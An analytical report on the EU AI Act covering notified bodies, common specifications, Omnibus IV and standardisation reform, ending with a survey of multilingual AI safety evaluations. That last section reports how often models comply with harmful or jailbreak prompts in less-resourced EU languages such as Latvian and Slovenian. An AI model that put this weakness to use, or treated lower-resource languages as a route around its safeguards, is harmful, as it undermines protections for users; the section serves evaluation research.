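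Elisabeth Schmitt, a German patient who had her implants removed, sued TÜV Rheinland for €40,000. The German courts asked the Court of Justice what the law on medical devices required of a notified body. In *Schmitt v TÜV Rheinland* (C-219/15), decided in February 2017, the Court ruled that a notified body has no general duty to make unannounced inspections or to examine devices or business records. But it must act with due diligence, and if it has evidence that a device may not comply, it must take all the steps necessary to fulfil its obligations. The Court also said that notified bodies exist to protect patients, but that national law determines when a patient can claim compensation.

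Schmitt lost her case because the German courts saw no sign that should have alerted the auditors. Later rulings were less favourable to notified bodies. In 2020, in a case brought by a health insurer, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that a notified body can in principle be liable to patients for breaching its duties, and sent the case back to a lower court. In 2021 the Court of Appeal in Paris found that TÜV Rheinland had been negligent. Courts in two countries thus judged the same body's supervision of the same factory differently, which suggests that a notified body cannot easily know in advance what "due diligence" requires.

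Medical device law has since changed, and notified bodies must now make an unannounced visit at least once every five years. Annex VII of the AI Act provides for "periodic audits" and does not mention unannounced ones, so a court could well apply the reasoning in *Schmitt* to it.

The software equivalent of PIP's fraud would be to submit one model for assessment and sell another. This would be easier to detect than the wrong silicone, because the notified body could record a digital fingerprint of the certified model and compare it with the version customers are running. Annex VII does not require this comparison, but making it would help a body show diligence.

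The other half of the ruling, that a notified body can't ignore signs of non-compliance, is harder to apply to AI. A surgeon can see that an implant has leaked, but a caller whom the software wrongly marks as angry will probably never know, so such signs may never reach the body. A published study showing that the software misreads callers with a foreign accent would be one such sign. When the body first examines the file, Annex VII goes further than the general duty in *Schmitt*, since a body that is dissatisfied with the provider's tests must carry out its own, as appropriate. Notified bodies must also carry liability insurance under the Act, unless their member state assumes the liability or carries out the assessment itself, and insurers may insist on more checks than the Act requires.

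### Is so much discretion a good thing?

When there is no test to apply, it helps if the assessor can adapt. The body in the example noticed the actors' voices because it was free to ask where the recordings came from. A fixed checklist written two years earlier might not have included that question. An assessor who has examined ten such products also learns where providers tend to go wrong. The Act helps spread this knowledge by requiring notified bodies to give other bodies that assess the same types of system relevant information about negative results and, on request, positive ones. Confidentiality rules keep most of it from the public and from other providers.

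Without a validated test, two notified bodies can judge the same system differently, and the provider chooses which one to hire. Suppose that five bodies would each independently refuse an unsound system 80% of the time. The provider of such a system has a 20% chance of obtaining a certificate if it can try only one body, but a 67% chance if it can try all five in turn.

The Act makes this harder by barring a provider from applying to several bodies at once and by requiring a body that refuses a certificate to inform all the others. A second body that knows of the refusal is likely to look more closely. But a provider can still talk informally with several bodies before applying to any of them, and those conversations produce no refusal that a body must report.

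The evidence on divergence between notified bodies comes mostly from medical devices, and much of it is anecdotal. In 2012 journalists from the *BMJ* and the *Daily Telegraph* invented a hip implant with faults like those of a model already withdrawn from sale, and a notified body in Slovakia was willing to approve it. After the implant scandal, the Commission and national authorities began to inspect notified bodies jointly, and the number of bodies for medical devices fell from about 80 to fewer than 60 within a few years, which suggests that some had not been competent. Neither fact shows how often competent bodies disagree. Measuring that would require sending the same file to several of them and comparing the verdicts. A useful first project for the coordination group would be to do this with an invented AI system.

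A notified body also depends on fees from the providers it assesses, even though the Act requires it to be independent of them and their competitors. Neither the body nor its assessors may help design high-risk AI systems or sell advice about them. Jacobs and colleagues note that scholars have criticised the Act for entrusting assessments to private bodies that have contracts with the providers.

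The best evidence that this matters comes from pollution control. Esther Duflo and three other economists ran a randomised experiment in the Indian state of Gujarat, where factories chose and paid the firms that audited their emissions. For some factories, the researchers assigned the auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, and had a second team repeat some of the measurements. Those auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the limit, and the factories then polluted less.

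The arrangement changed several things at once, so the result does not show how much of the effect came from payment alone. One of the changes was repeat measurements, which work only where a second team can measure the same thing. An auditor who knows that nobody can check a judgement about anger detection has less to fear from being lenient, so the case for breaking the link between client and assessor is probably stronger where no validated test exists.

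### The Commission as customer

The AI Act removes part of that link where the AI Office is responsible for third-party assessment. That responsibility covers many systems that a company builds on its own general-purpose model, as well as systems that form part of very large online platforms or search engines. Under the European Union's 2026 amendments, the provider applies to the Commission, and the notified body that does the assessment acts on the Commission's behalf. The Commission can withdraw the task at once if the body performs it badly.

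The provider still pays the notified body directly, but the Commission appears to choose it. That would remove the main reason for leniency, which is the hope of being hired again by the same client. If the maker of the anger software had built it on its own general-purpose model, this procedure would probably apply. A smaller competitor that used someone else's model would still choose its own assessor, unless its software was part of a very large platform. The stricter arrangement therefore depends on who made the underlying model, which has little to do with how hard anger is to measure.

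The scope is narrow because systems related to Annex I products are exempt from the part of the rule that concerns a company's own model, which leaves mostly biometric systems.

### Who can do the work now?

A body that wants to be designated applies to its country's notifying authority, which checks the body's independence and expertise and then notifies the Commission and the other member states. They have two weeks to object if an accreditation certificate supports the notification, and two months if it relies on other evidence. According to Jacobs and colleagues, the European association of accreditation bodies prefers the standard EN ISO/IEC 17065 for Annex VII work. The standard sets out how organisations that certify products should operate, but contains no method for testing AI.

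The rules on notification have applied since 2 August 2025, according to the *Notification* page of the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur. Germany planned to leave notification to the authorities that already designate notified bodies in each sector, so the Bundesnetzagentur would handle radio equipment. But after the 2026 amendments had been agreed, Team-NB, the association of notified bodies for medical devices, wrote that designation can begin only once the EU and the member states have adopted the necessary implementing acts, perhaps in early 2027. If that is right, no notified body will complete the new procedure this year.

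In 2026 the legislators added a list of codes, Annex XIV, that define what a notified body is competent to assess.

| Group | Number of codes | What they cover |
|---|---|---|
| Products | 11 | One for each law left in Section A of Annex I, such as those on toys and medical devices |
| Biometric systems | 3 | Remote identification, categorisation, emotion recognition |
| Technology | 8 | Among others, structured data, audio, text, images and video, generative AI, and emerging kinds such as agents |

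A body that wants to assess the anger software would presumably apply for the codes on emotion recognition and on signal and audio data. The codes describe broad types of system and technique. None refers to a property such as fairness or robustness, so a body can hold every code it needs without having shown that it knows how to examine bias.

Bodies that already work under one of the Section A laws may temporarily assess the AI requirements for products under that law without a new designation, provided that their existing one included a check of their independence and their competence in AI. A body designated before such checks covered AI would seem to fail that condition. Bodies already working under these laws must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028, and a body that works under several of them needs to apply only once.

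The duration of the temporary power is unclear. Recital 18 gives it 18 months from 27 July 2026, so it would end in January 2028, six months before the obligations for Annex I products begin, but Article 43(3) itself gives no end date. A body that has applied in time but is still waiting in August 2028 will want to rely on the article, which has more legal weight than a recital.

Biometric systems are in a worse position because the temporary power doesn't cover them and their obligations begin earlier, on 2 December 2027. Team-NB's timetable would leave a body less than a year to obtain its designation and finish its first assessments. Those assessments will also take longer than usual because most of the requirements have no standards.

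Team-NB expects bottlenecks, national authorities that apply the rules differently, and eventually "a failed implementation" for medical devices. It had given a similar warning before the deadlines moved (Taylor, 2025, *Euro Roundup*). Its members want quick and simple designation, which is a reason to discount these warnings somewhat. But the legislators concede much of the point in recital 2 of the amending regulation, where they list the late creation of national assessment frameworks as one reason compliance has cost more than they expected.

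The scarcity of notified bodies also affects the quality of their judgement. A body with a long queue has less reason to please any one client, since others are waiting, but it also has less time for the work that makes its judgement valuable, such as collecting 1,000 real calls and paying people to listen to them.

### Competence in a language

No code in Annex XIV specifies a language; the closest are the codes for text data and for signal and audio data. A body whose staff work only in German could hold the audio code and certify the Maltese version of the anger-detection software, although none of its assessors could tell whether a Maltese caller was shouting in anger or so that a deaf relative could hear.

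The general rules may fill part of the gap. Under Article 31, a notified body needs "the requisite competence in the specific field" and enough staff who know the relevant types of AI systems and data. A notifying authority could reasonably treat Maltese speech as a relevant type of data for a product sold in Malta. This interpretation is not explicit in the article, and another country's authority could read it differently.

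The Commission could add language codes by delegated act, a renewable power it holds for five years from 27 July 2026. It would have to justify them by technical progress, advances in knowledge or new scientific evidence. But the EU has 24 official languages, and perhaps no body would apply for the codes covering the smaller ones. A strict code for Maltese might then keep the software out of Malta, or lead providers to leave Maltese out of the intended purpose while customers there used the product anyway.

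A more practical option is to subcontract part of the work, for instance to a linguist at a Maltese university, which a notified body can do if the provider agrees. The notified body remains fully responsible and must have enough in-house expertise to evaluate the linguist's work, which is difficult if nobody on its staff understands the recordings. It could have a second Maltese speaker label the same calls without seeing the linguist's labels, and refuse to certify the Maltese version if the two often disagreed.

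## Can the Commission write the missing specification itself?

The European Commission may write a common specification if the standards organisations fail to deliver a standard. Any provider can use the specification, and a system that meets it gets the same presumption of conformity as one that meets a cited standard. A notified body's decision covers only one system and does not settle the question for other providers.

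### The conditions in Article 41

The conditions are set out in the European Commission's *Article 41*, a page of its online edition of the AI Act. The Commission must first have asked at least one European standards organisation for a standard, and the request must have failed in one of four ways:

- no organisation accepted it;
- the standards did not arrive by the deadline;
- the standards "insufficiently address fundamental rights concerns";
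- the standards do not comply with the request.

The Commission also cannot write the specification if it has cited a standard that covers the requirements or expects to cite one "within a reasonable period".

For high-risk systems, the missed deadline of August 2025 satisfies the first condition. The second is doubtful because the Act does not define a reasonable period. The risk-management standard is forecast for the end of March 2027, so the Commission could hardly say that it expects no standard within that time. It would have a better case on accuracy, where the standards committee opened a new project only in August 2026. Read literally, the condition might let one cited standard on cybersecurity block common specifications on everything else. That would make little sense, since other paragraphs of the same article treat the requirements separately.

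The first condition is not met for general-purpose models, because the Commission has never requested standards for them. It would have to request them and wait for a refusal, a missed deadline or an inadequate standard before it could write a specification under Article 41.

Even where both conditions hold, the Commission can choose whether to adopt common specifications. A recital of the Act, reproduced on Springlex, says the Commission should first consider whether the standard is late because of its technical complexity. This is sensible, since a problem that specialists could not solve will also be hard for officials. But the recital discourages common specifications in the cases where providers most need help.

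The Commission must consult the Act's advisory forum, which includes companies, researchers and civil society, with permanent seats for the European standards organisations. It must also tell the member states' committee on standardisation that it considers the conditions met. A second committee of national representatives then votes on the draft and can block it. Article 41 does not require a public enquiry like the one a European standard goes through.

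As of early December 2026, the Commission does not appear to have adopted any common specification for AI or published a draft of one. Waiting is defensible for risk management and cybersecurity, whose standards are well advanced, but harder to defend for accuracy, with the first obligations a year away.

### Voluntary, with a condition

If the Commission adopted a common specification on the accuracy of face recognition, a provider that followed it would get a presumption of conformity with the Act's accuracy requirement.

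A provider that did not follow a common specification would have to "duly justify" that its own solution meets the Act's requirements at least as well as the specification does. A provider that does not follow a harmonised standard has to show only that it meets the requirements. A common specification under the AI Act is therefore closer to a binding rule than a standard is.

The duty is workable if both solutions can be measured on one scale, such as the share of faces that a system misidentifies. It is much less workable for bias. If the Commission limited the difference between the shares of men and women that a recruitment program selects, a provider might prefer to equalise the program's error rates for the two groups. The program usually cannot satisfy both measures, and nothing in the Act helps an authority decide whether they protect people equally well.

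When a standard is adopted, the Commission assesses it in the usual way. Once it cites the standard, it must repeal the common specification, or the parts that cover the same requirements. Article 41 sets no transition period, so a firm that built its tests around the common specification might have to rebuild them, unless the standards committee copied the specification's text or the Commission allows time for the change.

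### Numbers for an HIV test

The common specifications for class D diagnostic tests contain real pass marks. Many of them are in Implementing Regulation 2022/1107, which has applied since July 2024. For a first-line test that looks for HIV antibodies in blood, it sets these figures among others:

| Blood tested | Minimum number of samples | Pass mark |
|---|---|---|
| Infected with HIV-1, the commonest type | 400 | The test detects every one |
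| Infected with HIV-2, found mainly in West Africa | 100 | The test detects every one |
| From unselected blood donors | 5,000 | At least 99.5% correctly negative |

At least 40 of the HIV-1 samples must come from subtypes other than B, the most common subtype in western Europe. A manufacturer therefore cannot pass with a test that works only on subtype B.

The Commission allows no missed infections but up to 25 false alarms in 5,000 donors. A missed infection could give HIV to a patient who receives the blood, whereas a false alarm wastes a donation and causes an anxious wait for a second test. Someone had to judge that one false alarm in 200 donors is tolerable, because measurement alone could not settle it. With only 400 HIV-1 samples, a test that detects them all could still miss up to about 0.9% of such infections in the long run, at the usual 95% confidence level.

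Reference samples made these numbers possible. Laboratories can establish by several independent methods whether a person is infected, then share frozen samples of that person's blood. Some collections include samples taken from one person over the first weeks of infection, which show how early a test reacts. For tests that also look for a viral protein, a preparation held by a British laboratory on behalf of the World Health Organization defines an international unit, and the test must detect 2 units per millilitre or less. Laboratories in different countries can therefore check the same claim. When the EU first adopted specifications of this kind in 2002, the Commission could set thresholds using measurements that virologists and blood banks had developed over decades.

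The Commission could do something similar for software that detects fractures. It could require testing on X-ray images from several hospitals, with each fracture confirmed by later scans and a minimum number of images of children and older people, and it could set a maximum miss rate. Unlike a blood test, software can memorise the test samples if its provider trains it on them, so an independent body would have to keep the reference images secret and replace them from time to time.

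Recruitment programs can't be checked against stored samples with known results, as HIV tests can, because nobody knows how the rejected applicants would have performed. The Commission could still adopt a rule that a bias score must stay below 5%, and the rule would look as firm as the one for HIV tests. But a common specification can only set a threshold, so it can't supply a measurement that science lacks.

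### Brain stimulators and lists of hazards

The Commission has also written common specifications with far fewer numbers. Implementing Regulation 2022/2346 sets them for products that resemble medical devices but have no medical purpose, such as coloured contact lenses, skin fillers, hair-removal lasers, and devices that stimulate the brains of healthy people with electric currents or magnetic fields. The law on medical devices required these specifications to address at least risk management and, where necessary, clinical evaluation.

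The manufacturer has to plan its risk management, identify hazards, evaluate and control the risks, and judge whether the remaining risk is acceptable. Separate annexes for each group of products list specific hazards and prescribe warnings and instructions. For brain stimulators, the hazards include long-term cognitive side effects, such as possible harm to areas of the brain that the device does not stimulate. The regulation sets no limit on how much cognitive change a buyer should have to accept, and it prescribes no validated test for it.

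Such a list has some value. A manufacturer that had never considered effects on unstimulated areas must now do so, and a notified body can refuse a file that ignores them.

A common specification on fundamental rights under the AI Act would probably look more like this one than like the HIV table. It could require every provider of recruitment software to examine how its program treats career breaks, part-time work and CVs written in a second language. Providers' files would then be easier to compare, but the specification would have the same weakness as a process standard.

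### A document drawn up for one product

In construction law, the manufacturer starts the process of filling such a gap, rather than the Commission. If a firm invents an anchor bolt that grips concrete in a new way and no harmonised standard covers it, the firm can apply to a technical assessment body, an expert organisation designated by a member state. The Construction Products Regulation of 2011 provides this route, and its 2024 replacement keeps it in much the same form.

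EOTA, the joint organisation of these bodies, then develops a European assessment document, which describes the kind of product, lists the characteristics that matter for its intended use, and gives a method for assessing each one. For the bolt, one method would be to pull samples out of cracked concrete and record the load at which they fail. The assessment body applies the methods and issues a European technical assessment with the results. The manufacturer bases its declaration and CE mark on that assessment. Once the assessment document is published, a competitor with a similar bolt can use it too.

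This procedure supplies a method without waiting for a full standard. It needs no pass mark because the manufacturer of a construction product declares how the product performs. Whether the bolt is strong enough for a particular balcony depends on national building rules and the engineer's calculations. Under the AI Act, however, the provider must declare that the system itself meets the requirements, so someone has to decide what level of performance is good enough.

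Copying the procedure for AI would take new legislation, because the Act gives a presumption of conformity only for cited standards and common specifications. Member states would have to designate bodies that can develop and validate test methods, which takes different skills from auditing a provider's file. The Act already provides for testing support structures, but they advise authorities rather than draw up methods at a provider's request. Legislators would also have to change who decides what to measure. In construction, the manufacturer and EOTA agree on the list of characteristics. If the maker of a recruitment program had the same influence, it could leave the treatment of career breaks off the list, and later providers assessed by the same method would not be tested on it either.

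With those changes, the procedure could work well for a new kind of diagnostic software, where the true answer eventually becomes known. It would do less for emotion recognition, which lacks an agreed definition of what is being measured and an agreed way to measure it. Engineers who test bolts by pulling them out of concrete have both for force.

### Omnibus IV

The Commission has not used Article 41, but legislators have been adding the same fallback to other product laws. In May 2025 the Commission proposed Omnibus IV, a package of amendments that would let it adopt common specifications under six regulations and thirteen directives. These include the laws on machinery, protective equipment, lifts, radio equipment and low-voltage electrical goods such as kettles. The package does not amend the AI Act.

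The negotiators reached a provisional agreement on 9 June 2026, and the member states' permanent representatives confirmed it on 26 June, according to the Council of the European Union's *Omnibus IV* (2026). Parliament approved it on 24 November, by 622 votes to 2 for the regulation and 627 to 4 for the directive, as Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Imprese* reported. As of 27 November, the Council had yet to formally adopt it, according to European Parliament Research's *Plenary round-up* (2026).

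Member states will have 24 months to write the directive into national law. Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor reports that the regulation will apply after 30 months, but the regulation's recitals postpone only the amendments on digitalisation, such as electronic instructions. The Commission's power to write common specifications may therefore begin sooner.

The new rules resemble Article 41 but differ in several ways that matter for a missing test:

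| | AI Act, Article 41 | Omnibus IV |
|---|---|---|
| Failure in the content of a standard | Does not comply with the request, or neglects fundamental rights | Does not comply with the request, or does not satisfy the requirements it aims to cover |
| Manufacturer or provider that uses another solution | Must justify a level at least equivalent | No comparable duty in the model article; a recital calls compliance "purely voluntary" |
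| Who can trigger a review of a weak specification | A member state | A member state or the European Parliament |
| Action without first requesting a standard | Never | As a last resort, for a limited time |

The Commission may use the last-resort power where Europe's standards organisations cannot adopt international texts as harmonised standards because the international standards organisations will not cooperate. The Commission must justify the exception in a report, and it may not adopt the specification unless the national representatives deliver an opinion. The power lapses 48 months after the regulation enters into force. In February, Parliament's internal market committee wanted the last resort to cover any "urgent concern" about non-compliant products, according to the European Parliament's *Amending certain Regulations as regards digitalisation and common specifications (Omnibus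 IV)* (2026). The final version is narrower, and under its recitals the Commission should also publish information about any outside contractors that help it draft.

### The October proposal

On 6 October 2026 the Commission proposed to replace the 2012 Standardisation Regulation, which governs how it requests and cites standards. Besides shortening deadlines, the Commission would make more use of technical specifications written outside the European system and let other standards developers contribute where a need is urgent or highly specialised, EUbusiness reported. Common specifications would remain a "targeted fallback measure".

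The outside specifications could matter for AI because much of the work on testing language models is done by universities, companies and research consortia that don't belong to CEN or CENELEC. A good test method could reach providers without a committee having to rewrite it. But a popular benchmark that nobody has validated could gain legal weight the same way, so the "defined conditions and safeguards" under which the Commission accepts such texts are important.

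Adach (2026) welcomes the proposal in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, published by the open-source advocacy group OpenForum Europe, and notes that the 2012 rules adapted poorly to fast-moving technologies, particularly software. Smaller firms are warier. In EUbusiness' *New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), the employers' group SMEunited warns that the plan could reduce their role to supporting EU legislation. In Small Business Standards' *Joint position paper on the proposal for a New Standardisation Regulation* (2026), issued on 3 December, three small-business organisations support the proposal's objectives but call for stronger representation.

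None of this is likely to help the first providers under the AI Act. Omnibus IV took 18 months from proposal to Parliament's final vote. At that pace, Parliament would vote on the new regulation in about April 2028, four months after the obligations for recruitment programs and biometric systems begin.

According to KAN's *Another Roadmap for the Revision of the Standardization Regulation Takes Shape*, the Commission had planned to revise the New Legislative Framework and the rules on market surveillance in parallel, as part of a "European Product Act". No proposal to revise the framework itself seems to have appeared by early December 2026. Such a proposal would be the first chance in almost twenty years to reconsider the premise that inspectors can assess a product without a standard.

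### Private standards as part of EU law

The argument over common specifications is partly about who may write rules with legal effect. Two Court of Justice judgments have made private standards look more like law than the standards bodies intended.

The first case, *James Elliott Construction* (C-613/14), began with cracks in a building in Dublin. James Elliott Construction had used stone supplied by Irish Asphalt, and the stone contained pyrite, a mineral that can swell. The Irish courts had to decide whether the stone matched the contract, which referred to a harmonised standard for such material. In October 2016, the Court held that it could interpret the standard because the standard formed part of EU law. A private organisation had written it, but at the Commission's request and under its supervision, and publication of the standard's reference gave it legal effects. The Court added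 that the standard did not bind the Irish court in deciding a contract dispute between two firms.

If standards are part of the law, people have a strong claim to read them. The non-profits Public.Resource.Org and Right to Know asked the Commission for free copies of four standards, three on toys and one on the release of nickel. The Commission refused because the standards were under copyright. In March 2024, in *Public.Resource.Org* (C-588/21 P), the Court annulled the refusal. It found an overriding public interest in disclosure, since people need to know the rules a product must meet and be able to check whether it meets them. It did not decide whether copyright can protect harmonised standards.

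The judgment threatens the funding of standards organisations, many of which rely partly on sales. It also affects ISO and IEC, whose texts many European standards reproduce. If they withhold their texts to protect their income, Europe loses a major source of standards. The last-resort power in Omnibus IV is very probably meant for this situation. In the October proposal, the Commission would write free access into law and set up online repositories of the standards.

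### Committee or Commission?

The Commission's case for common specifications rests mainly on speed and certainty. A firm shouldn't have to wait indefinitely because a committee can't finish, and the Commission says the present system struggles to keep up with rapid innovation. A common specification also avoids the problem of access, since the Official Journal publishes it free in the EU's official languages.

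Industry fears that the exception will become routine. DIGITALEUROPE's *Joint statement on the Commission’s proposal on Common Specifications* (2025), signed by associations from several sectors, warns of a "parallel structure" that would undermine the partnership between public authorities and private experts. BusinessEurope's *Common specifications* accepts a fallback, but only for a limited time and under strict criteria. These groups' members supply many of the experts on the committees and would lose influence, but the groups are right that the people who build a technology often know best where a test will fail.

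The standards organisations stress consensus. Their drafts go through national committees and a public enquiry. When CEN or CENELEC adopts a standard, its national members must withdraw any conflicting national standards. A common specification does not require such withdrawals, so it could leave firms with two competing technical texts.

Some of the criticism comes from public bodies with less at stake. In its brief *Common Specifications*, Sweden's National Board of Trade (Kommerskollegium) asks who will draft these texts and whether the process will be as open as standardisation. It also points out that World Trade Organization rules call for technical regulations to be based on international standards. KAN, a German commission that represents workplace safety interests in standardisation, published a critical assessment of common specifications in 2024, according to its *Standardisation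 in the context of European policy objectives*.

Civil society groups worry more about the committees. Corporate Europe Observatory argues that a few large companies dominate the work on AI standards, and the European Ombudsman has now asked the Commission for more transparency. Moving the work to the Commission would put a public authority in charge, but the Commission's drafting can also be opaque. Parliament can object that an implementing act exceeds the Commission's powers, but it cannot veto one. The committees at least let every national standards body comment on their drafts.

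The HIV regulation combines technical and policy decisions, though both sides tend to treat a specification as a single thing. Specialists should decide how to find antibodies in blood. But how many false positives donors should accept is a question of public policy, on which an engineer employed by a test manufacturer has no special authority. Likewise for AI, committees should write the test methods, and the Commission should set at least some of the pass marks, after open consultation and with reasons that others can challenge. Where no validated method exists, neither should set a pass mark yet.

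Article 41 fits this division badly because it treats a common specification as a replacement for a standard, not an addition to one. If the Commission cites the risk-management standard without restriction, even though the standard leaves the acceptable level of risk to the provider, it will have difficulty adding a limit of its own, because a cited standard will already cover the requirement. To keep that option open, the Commission would have to restrict the citation so that the presumption of conformity does not extend to the provider's choice of limit. It could then argue that this part of the requirement still has no cited standard. The Commission has to decide this before it cites the standard, which it could do as early as spring 2027.

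## What does research show about AI safety in languages that lack evaluations?

Most safety tests for AI are in English. *Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani, 2026) reports that 113 of the 144 safety datasets in one survey were in English only. A chatbot sold throughout the EU, however, has to handle 24 official languages and many others. Nearly all the research on this gap is about whether a model refuses harmful requests, such as a request for help with fraud. There is much less research on whether, for example, a recruitment program treats CVs in Estonian fairly.

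### Which languages have tests?

Only one study, *Towards Safe Multilingual Frontier AI* (Kanepajs, Ivanov and Moulange, 2024), appears to have tested all 24 official EU languages. It used Google Translate to translate 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts from English, and no native speakers helped to write the prompts.

Coverage has since improved for half of these languages. To build the RefusEU dataset, Krasnodębska, Kusa and Lipani had language models write harmful prompts directly in 12 languages, then manually audited 1,200 samples. A few languages have better data. For *PL-Guard* (2025), Krasnodębska, Seweryn and colleagues labelled Polish texts by hand to test the filters that flag unsafe content. In 2024 the research group Cohere For AI published prompts that speakers had written in eight languages, including French and Spanish. *Multilingual Safety Alignment via Self-Distillation*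 (2026) describes MultiJail as a set of 315 harmful prompts in ten languages, including Italian, with translations verified by native speakers.

| Best known test of harmful requests or content | Official EU languages |
|---|---|
| Speakers wrote or labelled it | English, French, Polish, Spanish |
| Speakers checked a translation | Italian |
| Models wrote it, and people audited a sample | Czech, German, Latvian, Lithuanian, Portuguese, Slovak, Slovenian |
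| Machine translation from English | Bulgarian, Croatian, Danish, Dutch, Estonian, Finnish, Greek, Hungarian, Irish, Maltese, Romanian, Swedish |

Some languages may belong higher in the table. *Safety of Large Language Models Beyond English* (Krasnodębska, Dziewulska and colleagues, 2026), the fullest survey, left out some single-language papers, where small tests by local researchers would most likely appear. German and Portuguese are among the ten non-English languages that datasets cover most often, so they probably have better tests than the table shows. Several languages in the last row also have narrower tests. For example, RTP-LX, a collection of toxic text, includes Danish, Dutch, Finnish, Hungarian and Swedish.

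A language's official status in the EU is a poor guide to how well safety evaluations cover it. Arabic and Russian, which many migrants in the EU speak, have more safety datasets than most official languages. Albanian now has a safety dataset too, described in *AlbanianLLMSafety* (2026). Catalan, a regional language, has a test of social bias that researchers in Barcelona adapted in 2025, but it seems to have no comparable test of how models respond to harmful requests.

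Developers have not made up for the lack of evaluations. *The State of Multilingual LLM Safety Research* (2025) looked at 24 leading models with published system reports. Twenty of the models supported many languages, but only five of the reports described safety training and adversarial testing in more than one.

### Ten languages, with human graders

The most thorough human grading comes from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of government AI safety institutes and similar offices. Singapore, Japan and the United Kingdom led the exercise and the EU took part, according to the Australian Department of Industry, Science and Resources' *Improving international testing of foundation AI models* (2025).

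*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports the results of tests that the participating institutes ran on two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2 (27B), in English, French and eight languages from outside the EU. The English set had 699 prompts on privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get round a model's safeguards. The institutes produced more than 6,000 translations for the other languages, and native speakers validated them. A third model judged whether each answer was acceptable. People from the institutes then judged the answers too, and their verdict prevailed.

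One model gave acceptable answers 85.1% of the time on average and the other 73.7%. Every language scored within roughly 10 to 15 percentage points of English. The models did worst on jailbreaks, where at least one of them gave an acceptable answer only about half the time in Japanese, Korean and Kiswahili. On privacy, English scored about 8 points below the best language for one model and 14 points below for the other.

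With about 700 prompts in a language, chance alone can move these averages by around three points either way, so it could explain a gap of two points but not one of 10. Most languages had only one test run and few annotators. Both models date from 2024. The exercise included only two official EU languages, both among the best covered, so we can learn little from it about Estonian or Greek.

### Twelve EU languages compared

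RefusEU uses less human grading but covers Europe far better. It has 1,400 prompts in each language, 100 for each of 14 kinds of harm. Two automated filters, Llama Guard 3 and PolyGuard, classified each answer as harmful or not, and GPT-4o mini settled disagreements. The table shows the share of prompts that drew a harmful answer from two sizes of Meta's Llama 3.1 model. The second column, from Kanepajs and colleagues, shows each language's share of the text in Common Crawl, a large archive of web pages.

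| Language | Share of web text | Harmful answers, smaller model (8B) | Harmful answers, larger model (70B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.8% | 0.6% | 3.3% |
| German | 5.3% | 0.7% | 0.4% |
| Spanish | 4.6% | 2.9% | 1.0% |
| French | 4.2% | 1.6% | 0.9% |
| Italian | 2.6% | 2.9% | 2.3% |
| Portuguese | 2.1% | 3.6% | 1.8% |
| Polish | 1.8% | 2.3% | 3.3% |
| Czech | 1.0% | 13.0% | 2.8% |
| Slovak | 0.40% | 12.2% | 2.4% |
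| Slovenian | 0.16% | 33.7% | 7.4% |
| Lithuanian | 0.16% | 15.4% | 4.9% |
| Latvian | 0.09% | 34.6% | 5.6% |

The smaller model answered more than a third of the harmful prompts in Latvian and almost none in English. Sampling error cannot explain this difference, since the 95% confidence interval for Latvian is about 32% to 37%. In the larger model the difference is only two percentage points, and the intervals for the two languages (about 2.5% to 4.4% and 4.5% to 7.0%) almost overlap.

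These intervals don't account for the judges' errors, which could be large. Latvian is not among the eight languages that Meta lists as supported by Llama Guard 3. The prompts are also synthetic, so they may not resemble what Latvians would ask.

### Have newer models closed the gap?

The most alarming figures come from earlier models. *Breaking the Dual Curse of Multilingual AI Requires Socio-Technical Guardrails* (Lucas, Irikefe and colleagues, 2026) repeats one such finding, that harmful output rises from 1% in English to 35% in languages such as Hausa and Javanese. In 2024, Kanepajs and colleagues tested five leading models and found a significant link between a language's scarcity of web text and harmful answers in only two, GPT-4o and Mistral Large 2. Their fitted curve for GPT-4o implies that it complied with about 4% of harmful prompts in English and 13% in Maltese.

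Later results are better. OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b gave harmful answers to at most 2% of the RefusEU prompts in each of the 12 languages. *AIR-BENCH Live* (July 2026) compares 14 models on 670 English prompts and on a full set of 2,680 prompts in four languages. The two newest, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, scored a perfect 1.00 on both. The other 12 averaged 0.03 lower on the full set, which slightly understates the gap between English and the other languages because the full set includes the English prompts. Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from 0.65 to 0.53, which implies about 0.49 in the other three languages.

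The safety gap between languages has very probably narrowed in the best models, at least for plain harmful requests in tested languages. But a perfect score also means that the test is now too easy to reveal any remaining difference, and it covered only four languages, while the EU has 24 official ones.

Developers' own reports add little evidence about the smaller languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 covers harmful requests in seven languages, of which only English and French are official in the EU. Without the instructions that Anthropic adds in its own app, the model responded harmlessly to 94.67% of these requests (±0.73 percentage points). This figure pools all seven languages, so it could hide a lower rate in one of them. If each language had the same number of prompts, six at 96% and one at 87% would produce almost the same total.

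*CultureGuard* (2025) reports that the safety gap between English and other languages is widest in small models and tends to shrink as models grow. The gap can be wide even for a major language. In *Response-Based Knowledge Distillation for Multilingual Jailbreak Prevention Unwittingly Compromises Safety* (2026), an automated judge counted 9 unsafe answers from Llama 3 8B to the English prompts in MultiJail and 52 to the Italian ones. Many firms build products on small open models because they are cheap to run, and those firms can't assume that safety results from the largest models apply to their own.

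### What translation does to a test

A provider could translate a good English test into Latvian, but nobody would have shown that the translation measures the same thing as the original.

Translating a safety test can change the meaning of its prompts. A Latvian speaker working with Kanepajs and colleagues read 19 harmful prompts that GPT-4o had answered in Latvian and found that two had become harmless in translation. One was originally a request for ways to "take advantage of marginalized groups" in business. The Latvian version was roughly a question about how to use the advantages of such groups, and GPT-4o recommended hiring a diverse workforce, which the automated scoring counted as a safety failure. This mistranslation made the model look less safe than it was, but a garbled prompt that the model cannot understand makes it look safer. A provider therefore can't correct for translation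 errors by adding a fixed margin.

Harms also differ between cultures. No English test contains a slur that exists only in Hungarian. In the joint exercise, Canada's annotators judged Cantonese prompts that translators had adapted to Hong Kong, and some of the prompts no longer described misuse under Canadian law. *BabelSafe* (2026) instead builds its benchmark directly in 13 language settings from local AI rules, without machine translation. This is a better way to find local harms, but scores can't be compared between languages because the questions differ.

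Translation can also change a test's difficulty. Some RefusEU prompts use youth slang or deliberate misspellings to see whether a model still recognises the harm. A translator who replaced these with standard language would make the prompt easier.

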